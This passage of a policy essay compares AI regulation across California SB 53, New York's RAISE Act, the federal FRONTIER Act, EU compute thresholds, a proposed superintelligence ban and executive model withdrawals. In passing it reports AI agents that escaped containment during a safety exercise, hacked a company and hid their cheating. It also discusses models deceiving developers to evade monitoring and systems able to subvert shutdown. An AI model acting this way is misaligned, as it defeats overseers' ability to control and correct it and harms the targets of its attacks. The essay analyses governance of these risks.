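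The first stage is already law in California, which enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a developer of such a model has over $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any risk assessments for models it uses internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It doesn't limit how much risk a developer may take, and it lets each developer define its own danger thresholds.

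The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute and revenue figures as California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is less than Anthropic pays SpaceX for two hours of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the original version allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million.

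New York's RAISE Act also shows how long even a modest law can take. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that legislators passed the bill in June 2025 and the governor signed it in December. She signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). At Epoch AI's rate, the compute used for frontier models will have grown about twelvefold between the bill's passage and the day it takes effect.

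Both laws give less early warning than a disclosure stage needs. They define four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them involve actual harm. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, for example, count only if they lead to death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating. If nobody was hurt, a developer would have to report such an attack only if it qualified as deception, and its lawyers could dispute whether the risk of catastrophe had risen enough.

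A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would close this gap and start the second stage. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's House office, counts theft of weights and loss of control as incidents whether or not anyone is hurt. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *HR9925*, lists annual audits by licensed outside bodies and an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, objects that the government would "see a lot, but still only act on large events". Auditors would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is hard because nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe well.

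The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). OpenAI supports mandatory outside reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But as of mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month, Senate negotiators were drafting a separate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

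The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have restricted them for three years, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. If Congress overrode state laws before agreeing on strong federal rules, the country could lose its first stage of regulation with no second stage to replace it.

Congress could shorten the wait between stages by writing the later stage into the earlier law, to take effect when testers find a specified capability. Lawmakers would then hold the slow debate before the danger arrived. But they would need a test that kept working as models improved, and METR's experience in 2026 shows how quickly a good test can become useless.

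### A fixed number in a growing field

The European Union's AI Act (2024) also uses a compute threshold, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

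A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. Suppose the largest training run used 10^26 operations in 2025, and the compute used by the largest run grows fivefold a year. Suppose also that each year developers train ten new models within a factor of ten of the largest run, ten more within the next factor of ten, and so on.

| Year | Largest training run | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 |
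|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^26 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 5 × 10^26 | 17 | 7 |
| 2027 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 24 | 14 |
| 2028 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 31 | 21 |

The figure of ten models is only an illustration. Whatever number is assumed, the yearly count of new models rises by the same amount each year while compute grows exponentially. In 2025, the European threshold covers developers up to 17 months behind the frontier, and by 2028 it covers those almost four and a half years behind. Better chips also cut the cost of a 10^25 run by about a third each year, so smaller companies can afford to exceed the threshold.

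Meanwhile, more capable models can fall below the threshold. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a result that took 10^26 operations in 2025 takes fewer than 10^25 just over two years later. A regulator therefore has to keep raising the threshold to cover only the frontier, but keep lowering it to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, so a single threshold can't do both.

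California has chosen to adjust its rules as the most advanced models change. Under SB 53, its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions so that they still apply to those models and their developers. This keeps the burden on a few large companies, but an ability to break into hospital networks is just as dangerous once it is two years old and widely available. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

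The European rules are easier to change. The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they extend the period. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. In California, the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass another law to make them. Between SB 53's enactment and the first deadline for those recommendations, frontier training compute will have grown more than sevenfold. New York's new AI office doesn't have to suggest updates until 2028.

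Compute is a poor measure of danger, but it has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders may be able to check it. SB 53 directs the department to favour definitions with both properties. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would fit the purpose better, but a developer wouldn't know whether the law applied until it had built the model. Regulators could use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which duties apply.

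### Stopping a takeoff before it starts

Regulation in stages could fail badly in a rapid takeoff. If capability doubled every three months, a developer's systems would become twice as capable between one quarterly summary and the next. A power to block releases would not help if the dangerous system never left the developer's computers. SB 53's revenue test could also miss the developer. A company like Safe Superintelligence, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as worth $32 billion, could reach the frontier with almost nothing to sell. Without $500 million in revenue, it would not have to publish a framework or send California any summaries of internal risks.

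Someone who expects a rapid takeoff might want a prohibition in place before it begins. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it that month. It has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligent systems permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

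The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than Good defined an ultraintelligent machine, because a system would not have to surpass people to count. Sanders and Casar include any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) objects that existing systems already qualify.

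The objection is strong. Current models match skilled people at many programming and mathematical tasks, though not yet at open-ended research. Whether they meet the definition depends on which people and tasks a court chooses for the comparison, and anyone who guesses wrong could face 20 years in prison. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That is closer to the danger the sponsors fear, but nobody has a reliable test for it. Common Dreams reports that the bill would also prohibit systems able to subvert shutdown commands. That ability is easier to test in a laboratory, but some existing agents may already have it.

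The sponsors could narrow the definition without giving up the ban. Even then, a ban in one country would not stop a takeoff elsewhere. The best downloadable Chinese models are only about five months behind the frontier in hacking. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, so its success would depend heavily on other governments.

According to Reason, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would not need to define superintelligence, but it would need to set a limit on how much AI research an AI may do. AI already does so much of the companies' research that a ban on any AI contribution would outlaw ordinary work. A ban on research with no human involvement would be easy to evade, because a company could keep one person to approve whatever the machines produced.

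Limiting the compute that AI researchers may use for experiments might work better than requiring human supervision. It would tighten a constraint that may already slow a software-only takeoff, and inspectors could measure chip use more easily than the quality of supervision. Amodei would only test for automated research, and only because it could accelerate the other three risks.

Sanders also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in March 2026, which would halt the construction of data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. The bill would do little to stop a software takeoff, but it fits a forecast in which AI improves because companies keep adding compute.

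### Making society harder to damage

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change work slowly, but they don't rely on that to limit misuse. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. They base their case for resilience on the balance between attack and defence, and on the difficulty of keeping dangerous models out of circulation.

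To defend against cyberattacks, they want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government agencies, and rewards for people who report flaws in products made outside the technology industry. Against biological attacks, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar materials, tracking of access to dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures would also work against attackers who don't use AI.

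Their historical example is software that finds flaws automatically, which has outperformed people for years and which anyone could download. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so the tools became a standard part of defence. This precedent is encouraging but only partly comparable, because the older tools mostly found flaws, whereas the newest models can carry out whole attacks. Repairs have also not kept up with discoveries in 2026.

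Kapoor and Narayanan oppose what they call extraordinary interventions, which restrict activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden people not directly responsible for it, or bypass the normal process of government. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. They expect a licensing system to keep growing, because each new open model would create pressure for tighter control. In the 1990s, the US government imposed export controls on encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and executive action later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

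They admit that resilience, their own programme, needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they don't think the American government is good at any of these. Protecting thousands of hospitals takes thousands of separate efforts, whereas one official can order one company to withdraw a model. That makes resilience slow, which is a problem when a hacking ability reaches the public in five months. Resilience also does little against a system that escapes its developer's control and is far more capable than the defenders' tools.

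Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly argues that people write detailed plans for building and aligning AI but say little about preparing society for it. It adds that even Amodei's essay lists areas to reimagine without examining what that would require. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who proposes pay insurance for people forced into worse jobs, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and better official statistics on job losses. But he gives hospitals and power grids much less attention than frontier models.

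### Powers kept in reserve

Winter and Bullock propose building the capacity to regulate now and leaving heavy restrictions for later, which suits a government that doesn't know which forecast is right. They assume that the benefits of transformative AI will probably exceed its risks, and that it will eventually need some regulation.

They want developers to report to government, and employees to have a safe way to warn officials about dangers. Governments would share information with close allies, learn to test models before release, and publish voluntary security standards for the whole supply chain. Taxpayers, rather than AI companies, would pay most of the cost. SB 53 already contains some of these measures, including reporting duties and protections for employees who raise concerns.

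Winter and Bullock also recommend definitions that officials can update without amending a statute, which would help with thresholds like California's. But this also lets an agency expand its own authority. Congress could reduce that danger by setting limits in advance, for example by letting officials change a compute threshold but not add new kinds of offence.

Preparation has little value in a rapid takeoff if officials can see the danger but have no legal power to act. A government following this plan would therefore need legal authority to issue orders quickly based on what it knows. The United States tried a version of this in June 2026.

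### An order, then a withdrawal

At the start of June, the White House issued an executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. It called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation the day after the order, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

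On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Officials went from a voluntary framework to a compulsory withdrawal in less than two weeks, while New York needed more than 18 months to bring a disclosure law into effect. The executive branch can clearly act fast enough for most growth forecasts. But the withdrawal bypassed Congress and restricted a company that makes general-purpose tools, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn about both. Before the order, they had placed voluntary testing low on their scale of extraordinary measures and feared that controls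 would escalate from there.

The government has also kept the framework largely secret, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that officials were still withholding details. Secrecy may protect information about cyberattacks, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials treat companies equally or learn anything useful from the tests. Amodei had welcomed the order as a small step towards a greater role for government. His own proposal would tie any decision to block a model to an outside assessment. A statute could add published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

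### Measures that suit every forecast

Some measures are useful whichever forecast turns out to be right, while others depend on one of them.

| Measure | Steady growth | Rapid takeoff | Slow effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on incidents and internal use | Provide evidence for the next law | Give early warning if frequent enough | Show where harm occurs |
| Protecting model weights | Delays the spread of new abilities | Keeps a decisive system from thieves | Gives defenders time |
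| Government staff who can test models | Can decide when a new stage is due | Can recognise a takeoff | Can correct exaggerated fears |
| Repairing weak computer systems | Reduces harm from each new model | Helps for a while | Reduces harm from existing models |
| Power to block a release | Useful once tests find a danger | May come too late | Seldom needed |
| Ban on superintelligence | Early, and hard to define | Possibly the only rule in time | Stops useful work |

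The first four are worth having even if AI stops improving next year. Models that anyone can download can already attack simulated company networks, so replacing an old system helps a hospital under every forecast. Protecting weights is less useful against models whose developers publish them, but it still prevents a thief from ending the five-month delay early.

The reporting rules must change to work under all three forecasts. Developers should have to report stolen weights and escaped agents before anyone is hurt, as the FRONTIER Act would require. The duty to report on internal use should also cover companies with little revenue. Quarterly summaries are enough if growth is steady, but a law could require monthly ones once AI leads most of a company's research.

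The case for a power to block releases depends more on the forecast, but the power imposes little burden if officials rarely use it and courts can review each decision. A permanent ban or a general pause imposes a heavy burden from the first day, so its supporters need much better evidence that a takeoff is near. Companies could supply some of that evidence by reporting their generation times, meaning how long they need to produce a better model, as Ord suggests. If those times fell from months to weeks, lawmakers would have reason to doubt the steady forecast before the more capable models reached the public.
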